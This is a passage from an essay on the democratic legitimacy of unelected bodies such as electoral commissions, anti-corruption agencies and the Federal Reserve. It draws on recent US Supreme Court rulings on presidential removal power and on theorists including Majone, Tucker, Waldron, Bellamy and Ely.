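Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the Supreme Court's three dissenters, accepted that officials should answer to the President but argued that the constitution values continuity of government and impartial administration too. She also thought the majority had treated one means of control as the only one. The President already chose the FTC's chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss commissioners for neglecting their work, and the agency's priorities had shifted from one administration to the next. Without protection from dismissal, the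 other safeguards fail as well. A limit on each party's seats, for example, means little if the President can dismiss everyone from the other party. By the time the Court ruled, the FTC had only two members left, neither a Democrat.

Her last objection was about who should weigh these values. Elected Congresses and Presidents had been creating commissions of this type since 1887, and now six judges had forbidden the practice. To protect voters' control over officials, the majority took a choice away from the representatives those voters had elected. Roberts answers that the constitution had already made the choice, which brings back Bickel's difficulty about a dead majority binding a living one.

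The argument from blame also has a weakness. Voters judge a President on war, taxes, immigration and everything else with a single vote, and very few will base that vote on the FTC. Trump is in his second term and cannot run again, so voters who object to what his FTC does cannot vote him out for it. Elections give voters some control over officials, but much less than the image of a chain suggests.

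The ruling also has limited legal reach because it interprets a constitution that has one President and sets up no independent commissions. Roberts relied on an 1839 case that let the President dismiss officials where the constitution had not fixed their tenure. The legal reasoning therefore doesn't cover countries that write a commissioner's tenure into the constitution, as South Africa does, though the argument about blame applies to them equally.

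### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to leave Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in office while her lawsuit continued. Trump had written to her in August 2025 that he was removing her over alleged false statements in mortgage documents, which she denied making. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) calls this the first attempt to remove a governor in the central bank's 111-year history. The statute lets a President dismiss a governor "for cause". According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the majority took this to mean a cause that shows unfitness for the post, and held that Cook should have had an explanation of the evidence and a chance to answer it. The Court reasoned that the government's reading would have made governors employees at will. It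 did not fully define "cause", as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out, so Trump may try again.

Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, inferred from *Slaughter* that if the Constitution forbids this protection for the FTC, it also forbids it for the Federal Reserve. Roberts replied that the founders knew from experience the harm that political manipulation of money could do, so they kept the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, largely outside the President's control. He said the Federal Reserve follows in that tradition.

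The history gives the exception little support. Those banks were mostly private companies and not central banks in the modern sense, as Roberts himself acknowledged, and Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* predicts that historians will find his account superficial. The Federal Reserve can also seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, as Sotomayor noted, and the majority in *Slaughter* had treated the power to seek penalties as plainly executive. The law firm Jones Day (2026) lists as unanswered how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while its governors keep their protection from removal.

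The practical reason is better, but it supports independence for more agencies than the Court allowed. If a President who wants cheap credit before an election should not control interest rates, a President who wants to win the election should not control the regulator of campaign money either. Yet Gorsuch listed that regulator, the Federal Election Commission, among the agencies whose independence had lasted "until today". Its members had been protected by custom rather than statute.

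Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined both majorities. Three of the four dissenters in *Cook* mainly objected that the Court had decided too much too soon. Thomas and Sotomayor took the consistent positions, at opposite extremes, since he would have let the President dismiss both officials and she would have let Congress protect both. Roberts had a sound reason for the exception, namely that people who stand to gain from misusing a power should not control it, but he could not state it as a general rule without undoing much of *Slaughter*.

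### Promises that governments cannot make alone

Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist who studied regulation in the European Union, turned a similar reason into a general defence of independent agencies. In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996), he argued that elected politicians create bodies they cannot control because they sometimes need people to believe a promise. He borrowed the idea from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who showed in 1977 that the best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement.

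Inflation is the standard example, which Robert Barro and David Gordon worked out in 1983. In a simple version, the government's loss is ½π² − a(π − πᵉ). Here π is the inflation rate, πᵉ is the rate people expected when they agreed their wages, and *a* measures how much the government values the jobs that unexpected inflation temporarily creates. Whatever people expect, the government minimises its loss by choosing π = a. If *a* is 4, a government that has promised zero inflation will be tempted to deliver 4 per cent. Workers expect this and build 4 per cent into their wages, so the inflation surprises nobody and creates no jobs. The government would do better, even by its own standards, if it could hand the decision to somebody who ignores the temptation.

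Majone argued in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) that politicians delegate for two reasons, which call for different kinds of official. If they only want to save time or obtain expertise, they need an agent who shares their aims and follows instructions. If they want to make a promise credible, they need a trustee, because everybody knows that they can order an obedient agent to break it. On this account, the protection from dismissal that Roberts treats as the defect is what makes the arrangement work. The arrangement need not defy the voters, since their elected representatives chose to bind themselves.

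The argument also applies to elections. A governing party may sincerely promise an honest count next year but be tempted to break its promise when it starts to lose. If the opposition expects cheating, it has less reason to accept defeat now. An independent commission lets each side believe the other's promises. But nearly everyone gains from a credible promise of low inflation, whereas a party that is sure it can win by cheating gains nothing from promising not to. Majone's reasoning, like Ginsburg's insurance theory, explains why a nervous legislature would set up an electoral commission, but it gives a confident one no reason to keep it.

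Majone restricted his claim to policies that can leave everybody better off. He thought elected majorities should make decisions that take from one group to give to another. Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied in 2006, in *Why There Is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, that few policies fit clearly into either category, since most regulation produces winners and losers. Interest rates are hard to classify, because a rise benefits savers but costs borrowers money.

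### Tucker's tests

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued that independent agencies are legitimate only if they pursue a purpose that elected politicians have set, and that legislatures have often delegated too casually. He proposed tests for deciding which tasks a legislature may properly give to an agency that day-to-day politics cannot reach. Tucker had mainly central banks and regulators in mind, but the tests also help to identify which of a guarantor's tasks are properly delegated.

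| Tucker's test | Electoral commission | Anti-corruption agency |
|---|---|---|
| Can the legislature state the goal clearly? | Yes for registering voters and counting votes; less so for drawing "fair" districts | Partly: a statute can define bribery, but nobody knows how much goes undetected |
| Are society's preferences stable, and is the problem serious? | Yes: hardly anyone openly wants a false count | Yes for bribes; less so for gifts, lobbying and jobs for supporters |
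| Would elected politicians struggle to keep the promise themselves? | Yes, most of all when they expect to lose | Yes, because the suspects may include ministers and party donors |
| Do the tools work, and can outside experts judge how officials use them? | Yes: observers and statisticians can check a count | Uncertain: Hong Kong's commission, founded in 1974, is a famous success, but many imitations have failed |
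| Can officials do the job without big choices about values or political power? | Yes when they count; no when they draw districts or bar candidates | Often no: the choice of whom to investigate, and when, can affect an election |
| Can the legislature oversee the work? | It has the means, but its members have a stake in the rulings | It has the means, but its members may be under investigation |
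| Will public esteem reward officials who do well? | Probably, though voters rarely notice a well-run election | Yes, which may tempt officials to pursue famous targets |

An electoral commission does well on these tests when it counts votes and badly when it decides who may stand. Mexico's INE does both, and it decided by one vote whether Morón could stand. An anti-corruption agency has an equally good case for independence, since ministers cannot credibly promise to investigate themselves, but its political power is harder to justify because it chooses whom to investigate.

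To reduce such discretion, Tucker wants the legislature to write an agency's purpose and powers into law and prescribe its procedures. He also wants the agency to publish the principles it will follow when it has a choice, to be open enough for elected representatives to monitor it, and to be subject to rules for emergencies. An anti-corruption agency could, for example, publish its criteria for opening a case and its reasons for closing one. A court would still decide guilt, so the agency would not both choose suspects and judge them.

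Legislative oversight is harder to repair. Parliament has little reason to sabotage a food-safety agency it has set up, and can usually be trusted to notice when the agency does badly, but it has strong reason to sabotage auditors examining its own members' expenses. Tucker's scheme depends on elected politicians who want the job done, whereas constitutions create guarantors for tasks that politicians have reason to frustrate. His tests therefore make a good case for delegating such tasks, but the oversight that is supposed to make the delegation legitimate comes from the people the guarantors are meant to restrain.

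### Impartiality as a source of legitimacy

The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Pierre Rosanvallon both try to justify unelected bodies without tracing all their authority to the politicians who set them up.

Pettit argues in *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) that democracy should make government follow reasons that citizens share, and that elected politicians are sometimes badly placed to apply them. They may lengthen prison sentences to satisfy public anger, pass moralistic laws on prostitution that leave the women involved worse off, or draw constituency boundaries to suit themselves. He would put such decisions at arm's length from parliament. His *Representation, Responsive and Indicative* (2010) explains how unelected officials can represent the public. Responsive representatives do what voters want because voters can punish them, while indicative representatives do so because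 of who they are and how they were chosen, much as a jury can represent a community that has no power to dismiss it. Electoral commissioners, if they represent the public, are indicative representatives.

Pettit's examples vary in strength. Politicians who draw their own constituencies are judges in their own case, and hardly anyone defends that openly. Sentencing is a much more doubtful example. Citizens who want longer sentences may be mistaken about deterrence, but they may also disagree about what criminals deserve, and Jeremy Waldron would settle that kind of disagreement by an equal vote.

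In *Democratic Legitimacy* (2008 in French, 2011 in English), Rosanvallon argues that elections rest on a useful fiction that the majority stands for the whole people. Majority vote is a good way to decide who governs, but a majority is still only part of the people. An institution can also serve the whole people in a negative way, if no party or interest can take it over. Rosanvallon separates independence from impartiality. A statute can make an official independent on her first day, but she has to earn a reputation for impartiality case by case, by hearing all sides and giving public reasons, and she can lose it. William Humphrey illustrates the difference. After 1935 the law protected his kind of independence, yet he had described his own commission as a "publicity bureau" used to spread socialist propaganda.

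Neither author fully answers the question behind the argument from the chain, which is who can stop an official who goes wrong. Impartial officials also make mistakes, and the public cannot vote them out. But the argument is incomplete. If ministers appointed and instructed the officials who counted the votes at the next election, and could dismiss them at any time, the chain would be intact, but voters would have good reason to doubt whether they could still remove the government.

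### Taking the power back

Delegation has a good democratic defence as long as elected representatives can reverse it. If a simple majority could repeal an agency's statute but chooses not to, year after year, parliament shares responsibility for what the agency does. Roberts appealed to something like this in *Cook*. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) quotes him as writing that any change to the scheme "must come from Congress, not the courts".

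Even a delegation made only by statute can be hard to reverse. Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that a President will want to veto any bill that takes power away from him, so Congress may need two thirds of both houses to recover what it gave away by a simple majority. Congress probably gave the independent agencies some of their powers because the President could not control them. Now he can, and Congress could take those powers back only if he agreed or two thirds of both houses overrode his veto.

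In South Africa, by contrast, reversal was too easy. The Scorpions, an elite investigating unit within the prosecution service, were protected only by statute. They investigated Jacob Zuma for corruption. In December 2007 the African National Congress elected Zuma as its leader and resolved to disband the unit, and Parliament passed the necessary laws the following year. In *Glenister* (2011), the Constitutional Court ruled by five votes to four that the police unit that had replaced the Scorpions was not independent enough, and that the constitution required the state to maintain a sufficiently independent one. The Public Protector's office, which has constitutional protection, survived, and in 2014 it told Zuma to repay the state.

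If a government can cancel a promise whenever it likes, the promise is worth little. Majone's argument therefore supports writing the body into the constitution, where a government cannot easily change it. Yet the more firmly a constitution protects the body, the less sense it makes to say that today's voters have delegated anything to it. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, to explain how people bind themselves. He revised his view in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), conceding that constitution makers are usually binding other people.

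Constitutional protection may also fail when citizens need it most. Mexico's two-thirds rule stopped Sheinbaum's electoral overhaul. But in late 2024, when Morena and its allies had two thirds, they amended the constitution to abolish the independent transparency institute, which could order officials to release information, and moved its work into the government. The rule constrained the coalition only when it was divided, although a united coalition has more power to abuse.

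A constitution can limit the damage by protecting a body's existence, the way its members are chosen and their security in office, while leaving most of its powers to ordinary law. South Africa's constitution does this to some extent, since it lets Parliament add to the Public Protector's powers and regulate their use. A government could still weaken the body by cutting its powers, but it would have to do so in public and could not choose its own commissioners. How much to entrench should depend on what voters might reasonably want to take back. No majority has a legitimate interest in taking back control of vote counting, so citizens lose nothing they were entitled to when a constitution prevents it. A majority may well have a reasonable view about which offences should keep a candidate off the ballot, and if the constitution permanently gives that decision to commissioners, delegation no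 longer explains why the commissioners' view should prevail.

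## The objection that citizens as equals should have the last word

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) argues in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* that when citizens of a reasonably healthy democracy disagree in good faith about what justice requires, the elected legislature should decide. His reason is that a legislature comes closest to giving each citizen's view equal weight. The essay concerns courts that override statutes and hardly touches on electoral commissions, anti-corruption agencies or ombudsmen, but much of what he says about judges applies to anyone who has the last word without having won an election.

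He objects to strong judicial review, in which a court can refuse to apply a statute and so leave it without effect in practice, but not to weak review. British judges, for instance, may declare that a statute conflicts with protected rights, but the statute stays in force unless Parliament or a minister changes it. He also accepts that courts may hold ministers and officials to the law, since hardly anyone thinks that winning an election entitles the executive to break it. An ombudsman who reports that a ministry ignored its own rules is doing something close to these accepted practices.

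### Waldron's four assumptions

Waldron argues only about societies that meet four conditions:

- Democratic institutions work reasonably well. All adults can vote, elections are fair and regular, and the legislature debates with care and can reform the electoral system if people find it unequal.
- Courts also work reasonably well. They are independent, they wait for litigants to bring cases, and they mostly do not see themselves as representatives.
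- Most citizens and officials care about individual and minority rights, and the country has a bill of rights.
- People who care about rights still disagree, reasonably and in good faith, about what those rights are. Waldron's examples include abortion, affirmative action and limits on campaign spending.

These conditions describe how institutions work, and Waldron expects such a society to pass some unjust laws. The argument depends mostly on the last condition. If people disagree about whether a law violates rights, they cannot settle the matter with a rule that the legislature's decision stands unless it violates rights. They need a procedure that both sides can accept while still thinking the other side is wrong.

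Waldron distinguishes two kinds of reasons for choosing a decision procedure. Outcome-related reasons concern how likely the procedure is to produce the right answer, and process-related reasons concern who is entitled to take part, whatever the answer. For example, a parent has the right to decide whether to punish her child, even if a stranger on the bus would judge better.

### Which body gets the answer right

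Waldron disputes three reasons lawyers often give for thinking that courts decide questions of rights better than legislatures: judges see the individual whom a law has harmed, they work from a bill of rights, and they give reasons. He says that by the time a case reaches a supreme court, campaign groups have usually picked the litigant to suit their argument, and the case contains little about the actual person. He argues that drafters word a bill of rights vaguely to get past disagreements, and judges then argue about the wording. He also complains that the US Supreme Court's fifty-page opinion in *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion case, has only a few paragraphs on the moral questions, whereas a 1966 House of Commons debate on a bill to liberalise abortion fills about a hundred pages and deals directly with the status of the fetus and the predicament of pregnant women. Even members on the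 losing side praised the way the House had listened to them.

The debate Waldron cites makes legislatures look better than they usually do. Party leaders had let their members vote as they wished, as Waldron acknowledges, and they rarely do so for bills on election rules. But he claims only that the outcome-related reasons are inconclusive, and one good debate is enough to show that legislators can reason well about rights.

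Some of his criticisms of judges do not apply to guarantors. An ombudsman deals with the person who complained, an electoral commission works mostly from detailed statutes, and neither has to build its case from old precedents. But guarantors do worse than courts at reasoning in public. A court hears both sides in the open and publishes a judgment, often with dissents, whereas an anti-corruption agency can drop a case without explanation. If it never opens a case, outsiders may not know there was one to consider. Unlike a judge, the agency also chooses its targets.

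Mark Tushnet's criticism of mission commitment also applies to outcomes. People who join an anti-corruption agency tend to care more about corruption than most citizens do, and their careers depend on finding it. So they are likely to read doubtful conduct as corrupt and to give little weight to the harm that pursuing it can do, such as paralysing the government or removing the leading candidate from an election. Legislators answer to voters who care about that harm too. Courts are unelected, but they hear many kinds of case and have no particular stake in any one constitutional norm.

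Brazil's Car Wash investigation shows how much damage this can do. Federal prosecutors, whose independence the constitution protects, uncovered enormous bribery at the state oil company and won convictions across several parties. In 2017 the judge Sergio Moro convicted former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and the electoral court then barred Lula from the 2018 election while he led the polls. Jair Bolsonaro won and made Moro his justice minister. Leaked messages later showed Moro advising the prosecutors, and in 2021 the Supreme Court annulled the convictions and held that Moro had been biased. Partisanship, rather than excessive zeal, could explain much of this. But a rule against bias would not stop an honest investigator who pursues every party's leaders equally zealously without considering what voters lose.

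Mission commitment does little harm in tasks that involve no such choice. An official can hardly be too devoted to counting the votes correctly.

### Why these people, and why a majority of them

Waldron's process argument begins with a citizen on the losing side of a decision who wants to know why she should put up with it. She asks why these particular people should decide a matter that affects her, and why they did not give more weight to those among them who agreed with her. If a legislature of 500 made the decision, both questions have decent answers. She had an equal vote in choosing the 500, and majority voting gives each member's opinion the greatest weight possible while giving the others the same. Together, elections and votes in the chamber approximate a vote among all the citizens.

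Waldron argues that courts can justify their authority to a citizen much less well than legislatures can. He grants that judges gain some legitimacy from being chosen by elected politicians, but legitimacy is partly comparative, and the legislature's connection to the citizen is far closer. He also finds it odd that judges settle their disagreements by majority vote. Legislators have a claim to equal weight because they represent citizens who have one, but judges represent nobody, so fairness gives no reason why five of them should defeat four.

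The same questions are awkward for Mexico's INE. Six of its councillors voted to bar Raúl Morón from running for governor of Michoacán, and five did not. Political equality gives a voter who wanted him as governor no reason why the six should prevail over the five.

A defender of commissions might justify their majority votes with a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each of *n* voters is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of C(*n*,*k*)·*p*^*k*·(1−*p*)^(*n*−*k*) over every *k* greater than *n*/2. When *p* is above one half, larger groups are more likely to be right. Eleven commissioners who are each right 80 per cent of the time choose correctly in about 99 per cent of cases, but so do 500 legislators who are each right only 55 per cent of the time. Waldron points out that anyone who defends a small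 expert body this way must answer the same argument for a large elected one. His reply is weaker than the arithmetic suggests, because legislators who follow a party line do not judge independently. If all 500 follow one of two leaders, the chamber is right only as often as the leader of the larger party, though commissioners who owe their seats to those leaders may be no more independent.

Defenders also say that people who dislike a ruling can amend the constitution, and that if they do not, they have tacitly accepted it. Waldron answers that a supermajority rule favours whatever the unelected body has already decided. For example, Claudia Sheinbaum's electoral overhaul won a majority but not the required two thirds, so its defeat did not show that Mexico's elected representatives endorsed the institutions she wanted to change.

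*In Defense of Judicial Review* objects that better decisions might justify a loss of procedural legitimacy. Waldron would agree if somebody could show that the decisions were better. Hutchinson (2009) thinks that nobody can. He argues that we have no reliable way to identify the correct answer to a contested question of rights, so any argument from outcomes depends on an argument about who should decide. This is plausible for a limit on campaign spending but not for a vote count, which observers from every party can check against the ballots. Much of what electoral commissions do can be checked in this way.

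### Equal votes as protection against domination

In *Political Constitutionalism* (2007), the political theorist Richard Bellamy reaches a similar conclusion from the republican tradition, which holds that people are unfree whenever somebody has arbitrary power over them, even if that person treats them kindly. He argues that judges who answer to no electorate hold this kind of power. He defends political constitutionalism, the view that equal votes, party competition and parliament limit power better than unelected bodies with the last word. According to Latham-Gambi's *Political Constitutionalism and Legal Constitutionalism*, supporters of this view regard disagreement as a natural part of social life and politics as a mostly healthy way of managing it. They are suspicious of any "higher law" that stands above ordinary politics.

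Bellamy argues that elections can be expected to produce good results as well as fair ones. Usually no group is large enough to win alone, so a party that wants to govern has to appeal to many groups, and a group that loses one election may belong to the winning coalition at the next. Politicians therefore have an incentive to consider everybody's interests, and citizens have an incentive to listen to people whose support they may need. *Political Constitutionalism* contrasts this balance of power with a separation of power, which weakens these incentives because a group that can get what it wants from another branch does not have to persuade anyone else. By the count Waldron uses, American courts struck down about 170 labour statutes between 1880 and 1935. Employers who could win in court had less need to bargain with workers or convince voters.

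Ombudsmen do not threaten this mechanism. They mostly deal with grievances, such as an unpaid pension, that matter greatly to one person but cannot swing an election, and most can only recommend a remedy. An electoral commission that counts votes honestly helps the mechanism work, because parties court voters only if votes can remove them from office. Bellamy's reasoning is much less favourable to an electoral commission or anti-corruption agency that can remove a candidate from the race, because parties may then find it easier to file complaints against an opponent than to win over that opponent's supporters.

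Publicizing corruption, by contrast, can help voters hold politicians to account. In a 2008 paper, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied Brazilian municipalities that the federal government had chosen by lottery for spending audits. They found that mayors whose audits revealed corruption did worse at the next election, especially where a local radio station could broadcast the findings. The unelected auditors informed voters but left the decision to them. An anti-corruption agency that published its evidence and left punishment to the courts and the electorate would fit Bellamy's theory well.

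Philip Pettit, who works in the same republican tradition as Bellamy, argued in *Depoliticizing Democracy* for putting some decisions outside parliament's direct control. The two disagree mainly about whose power citizens have most reason to fear. Party competition, the mechanism Bellamy relies on, does not remove a governing party's temptation to rig the vote count and may well strengthen it.

### Judges in their own case

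Defenders of unelected bodies often invoke the maxim that no one should be a judge in their own case. If a majority decides what rights the minority has, or a governing party decides how elections work, the people with the most to gain are the judges. Waldron replies that every final decision-maker judges its own case. Unless appeals go on for ever, some person or body has the last word, and it rules on whether its own view is acceptable. Moving the last word from parliament to a court, or from a court to a commission, only changes who judges their own case.

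This argument works against the loosest form of the maxim that no one should judge their own case, since anyone with the last word judges the merits of their own opinion. But it confuses having an opinion with having a stake in the result. Only some decision-makers also stand to gain or lose by the result, as ministers do when they decide whether to investigate their own contracts. We can often find someone without that kind of stake, even though everyone has an opinion.

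Waldron offers a better test when he distinguishes the majority that votes for a decision from the majority whose interests are at stake in it. He admits there is reason to worry when they are the same people. They are not the same on abortion, where men and women vote on both sides, but they nearly always are on constituency boundaries, because the governing party's legislators vote together and gain together. He calls the American system of drawing districts "disgraceful" and accepts that legislators' self-interest may be to blame there. He denies that the problem is general, and cites New Zealand's parliament, which in 1993 replaced first past the post with proportional representation and so put many incumbents at risk. But New Zealanders had voted for the change in two referendums, so it may be better evidence of what voters wanted than of their legislators' willingness to act alone.

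This is the kind of case on which John Hart Ely built his defence of judicial review. For Waldron, an unelected body does not escape the objection merely because it deals with the rules of the contest rather than with policy. People disagree about those rules too, and nobody would accept a procedure that excluded women from settling them just because it concerned only rules. Commissioners can also have a stake of their own. A commission that decides the extent of its own powers is as much a judge in its own case as any parliament.

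Waldron himself says that his argument does not hold where its assumptions fail. They seem least secure in some of the countries that have relied most on guarantors, where constitution-makers had just come out of dictatorship or civil conflict and had little reason to trust the next government. But showing that the assumptions fail does not justify giving power to an unelected body. Its members may share the legislature's faults, which is quite likely if the legislature chose them. Legislators may also become less responsible once they know that somebody else will correct their mistakes.

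Waldron is similarly cautious about the claim that unelected bodies protect unpopular minorities. A human rights commission may protect prisoners whom politicians ignore, if commissioners sympathise with prisoners more than the public does. Defenders of such bodies usually assume that sympathy for minorities is strongest among the elite. Waldron thinks this varies from case to case, and suspects the assumption comes partly from an old prejudice against ordinary voters.

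### A commission that lowers the spending limit

Suppose a parliament votes by 300 to 200 to let each party spend 40 million on a campaign. The constitution instructs an eleven-member commission to keep elections fair, and the commission votes six to five to cut the limit to 20 million. Only a two-thirds majority can restore the higher limit. Supporters of the higher limit say that spending money is a way of speaking, and that new parties need to spend to become known. Their opponents say that equal votes count for little if rich donors decide whose message voters hear. Both sides care about political equality, and neither is unreasonable.

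A citizen who wanted the higher limit has good reason to complain. The representatives she helped to elect supported it, but the unelected commissioners rejected it by one vote. The word "fair" in the constitution does not settle whether the limit should be 20 or 40 million. The commissioners may know more than she does about how each limit would affect a campaign, but that knowledge does not determine how much freedom to spend is worth giving up for a given gain in equality.

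The best reply is that the 300 may have voted in their own interest. If the governing party raises several times as much money as its rivals and passed the act alone, its majority probably deserves little deference under Waldron's test. If the main opposition party also voted for the act, there is less reason for suspicion, although established parties may still share an interest in keeping new parties short of money. But even a self-serving vote is only a reason to stop parliament's figure from taking effect, not a reason for the commission to choose another one.

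An unelected body can also decide the other way. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the US Supreme Court struck down limits Congress had set on candidates' spending, and in *Citizens United* (2010) it struck down a ban on independent election spending by corporations. Many people who would welcome the imaginary commission's decision deplore these rulings. Waldron quotes the constitutional lawyer Charles Black, who called opposition to judicial review "a sometime thing" because people tend to drop it when they like the result.

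The citizen's complaint loses force if the commission can only publish a report objecting that 40 million is too much, because parliament could still pass the act. Waldron respects the case for such arrangements, since legislators do not always notice which rights a bill affects. Britain's Electoral Commission is in roughly this position on spending limits. It can recommend a change, but ministers set the limit by order, and in November 2023 they raised it from about £19 million to about £34 million for a party contesting every seat in Great Britain. Voters who disapproved could vote against the government at the 2024 election, though presumably very few chose a party on that issue.

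Waldron's citizen would have little objection to a power to investigate either. If the commission can make parties open their accounts, she knows more when she votes. Any objection she had would be to how the commission chooses its targets, because a body that examined only one party's accounts before an election would favour the others even if it made no binding decisions.

A power to delay gives citizens the last word if the delay really ends. The commission might hold the new limit back until after the next election, so that voters could judge the parties that supported it before it helped them. An ordinary majority in the new parliament could then bring it into force. An override that looks equally easy on paper can be hard to use in practice. Canadian legislatures seldom use their power to override Charter rights, partly because doing so appears to admit that they are violating them.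 Waldron therefore counts Canadian courts as having strong review. The legal scholar Jeffrey Goldsworthy replied that voters who do not want their legislature to use the override are making a democratic choice that Waldron ought to respect. Latham-Gambi doubts that such halfway systems are stable, because people tend to fall back on seeing either the courts or parliament as supreme. A delay that expires is safer than an override, because it ends without anyone having to vote against fairness.

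When a commission can make binding decisions, the force of Waldron's objection depends largely on who wrote the rule being enforced. If parliament sets the limit at 40 million and the commission fines a party that spent 45 million, it is enforcing a decision of the citizens' own representatives. The party can appeal to a court, and parliament can change the limit by an ordinary vote. The objection has little force here, except where the statute leaves the commission as much room for judgment as Mexico's apparently left the INE. If the commission replaces parliament's limit with its own, and entrenchment prevents parliament from reversing the change by an ordinary vote, the objection applies in full unless there is good evidence that the majority was rigging the contest.

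The objection is strongest when an unelected commission can remove someone from office, because voters have already chosen that person. If the commission could unseat a member of parliament for overspending, a precise spending limit, proof in open court and an early by-election would answer much of the objection, since voters could choose the replacement themselves. But if it could remove her for lacking "integrity", its members would be judging her character, which her constituents have a better claim to do.

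## The defence that unelected bodies keep political competition fair

Constituents can judge a representative's character only at an election that she could lose. A governing party that draws its own districts, keeps rivals off the ballot or postpones the vote prevents that judgment, often with only an ordinary majority in parliament. The democratic defence of unelected bodies is that an official who stops a party from rigging the next election overrides the voters' representatives so that the voters can still replace them.

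### Ely's argument from distrust

The American constitutional lawyer John Hart Ely gave this defence its best-known form in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), a theory of when the US Supreme Court should strike down laws. He had worked out its core in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (Ely, 1978), where he conceded much to the critics of judges. He argued that in a representative democracy, elected politicians should choose between competing values, and citizens who disapprove can vote them out. He thought judges with life tenure have no special knowledge of what citizens value, so they should not strike down a law merely because they dislike it.

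Representative democracy works only if voters can remove the people in power and those people look after everyone they govern. Ely thought it could malfunction in two ways. Politicians may block the channels of political change to keep themselves in office and their rivals out. Or a majority may keep favouring itself at the expense of a minority whose votes it never needs, even though nobody has lost the right to vote.

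Tennessee's legislature had not redrawn its districts since 1901, although people had moved to the cities. By the time *Baker v. Carr* reached the Supreme Court in 1962, about 40 per cent of the voters elected 63 of the 99 members of the lower house. City voters could not change this through elections, because the legislators who would have had to redraw the districts owed their seats to the old ones. The Court allowed the challenge to go ahead, and two years later it required districts of equal population.

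Ely found both malfunctions in a footnote to *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), in which the Court upheld a federal ban on shipping adulterated milk between states. Justice Harlan Stone wrote that judges should normally defer to legislators, but might look harder at laws that restrict the political processes people use to get bad laws repealed, and at laws that arise from prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities".

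Ely thought elected politicians should be trusted least to decide when the political process had malfunctioned. He favoured judges mainly because their jobs do not depend on the next election, rather than for their expertise, since politicians know at least as much about how politics works. He compared judges to antitrust officials, who act when a market stops being competitive but do not set prices, and to a referee, who penalises an unfair advantage whichever team is winning.

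He also argued from American history. Of the eleven amendments to the US Constitution ratified between 1913 and 1971, five extended the vote, while the one that enacted a moral value, the prohibition of alcohol, lasted only fourteen years. This historical argument applies less well to other countries. South Africa's constitution, for example, protects housing and dignity as well as elections. His reasoning about malfunctions, however, applies to any country with elections.

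Ely also quoted a warning from James Madison that counts against his own argument. Madison considered protecting minorities by setting up a power independent of the majority, but called this a "precarious security" because such a power might side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone. He preferred to rely on the variety of interests in a large republic. Ely replied that this variety had done little for black Americans. This is a strong reply, but Madison's worry still applies wherever a party has captured the independent body.

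### Parties and conflicts of interest

Mark Tushnet and Tarun Khaitan extended Ely's defence of courts to electoral commissions and anti-corruption agencies, starting from the way parties changed the separation of powers. Madison had expected the legislature and executive to restrain each other out of rivalry, but Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that the two branches cooperate when one party controls both and compete when different parties do. Tushnet draws on their work in *Institutions for Protecting Constitutional Democracy* (2021), and in *Institutions Protecting Constitutional Democracy* (2020) he justifies such bodies by "a particular type of conflict of interest". The people who control both branches gain from bending the electoral rules and lose from investigations of corruption.

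Khaitan argues that none of the three traditional branches is suited to running elections. A new government might remove its predecessor's bias from the electoral rules, but it would have no reason not to add its own. Putting the opposition in charge would only reverse the problem, and putting government and opposition in charge together would tempt them to exclude everybody else. Courts lack the staff and equipment. Tushnet adds, drawing on the legal theorist Lon Fuller, that courts are badly suited to "polycentric" problems, in which each decision alters many others. Moving one polling station, for example, changes the queues at all the neighbouring ones. No court could have compiled an electoral roll the size of India's, which had about 968 million voters in 2024.

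When Bangladesh put unelected caretakers in charge of the government before elections, politicians shifted their efforts from the election to the choice of caretaker. From 1996 a caretaker government, normally led by the most recently retired chief justice, took over before each election. In 2004 the governing party raised the judges' retirement age, and the opposition said the purpose was to put a former ally in line for the job. Street violence followed in 2006, the army intervened to back a new caretaker government, and the election took place almost two years late.

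Officials with a conflict of interest should not run an election, but it does not follow that appointed officials should, because a different elected official might be suitable. Many American states elect their chief election officer. In 2018 Brian Kemp, Georgia's secretary of state, supervised the election in which he won the governorship by about 55,000 votes. As long as parties organise elections, even a secretary of state who is not a candidate will usually belong to a party that has candidates. Appointed officials do not need to campaign, but appointment removes the conflict only if no single party can choose them.

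Tushnet does not expect any rule to keep these bodies entirely out of party politics. *Fourth-Branch Institutions and Political Oppositions* supports him with four Latin American cases, and treats impartiality as an ideal for designing an institution but an imprecise standard for judging what it does. On this view, a commission may reasonably protect itself by considering how parties will react, provided it neither expands its own power excessively nor gives in out of near-cowardice. This is realistic, and it also means that a losing party will often be right to complain that a commission "acted politically", but that the complaint alone proves little.

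### Fragile democracies and further kinds of failure

Waldron's case against judicial review assumes institutions in good working order. Issacharoff (2019), in *Judicial Review in Troubled Times*, starts from democracies without such institutions. He compares constitutional courts to central bankers, who insist on stability while politicians pursue short-term gains. His book *Fragile Democracies* (2015) makes the case for courts in countries that have recently left authoritarian rule. His least controversial category of review stops officeholders from escaping accountability to voters, and he gives varied examples, including ones from Taiwan and North Carolina.

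Taiwan's history contains a clear example. In 1999 the National Assembly amended the constitution to lengthen its own members' terms by about two years and to end direct elections to the Assembly. The constitutional court struck the amendment down in March 2000. Annulling part of a constitution is an extreme use of unelected power, but the delegates had given themselves time in office that voters had not granted, and the ruling put them back under the voters' control.

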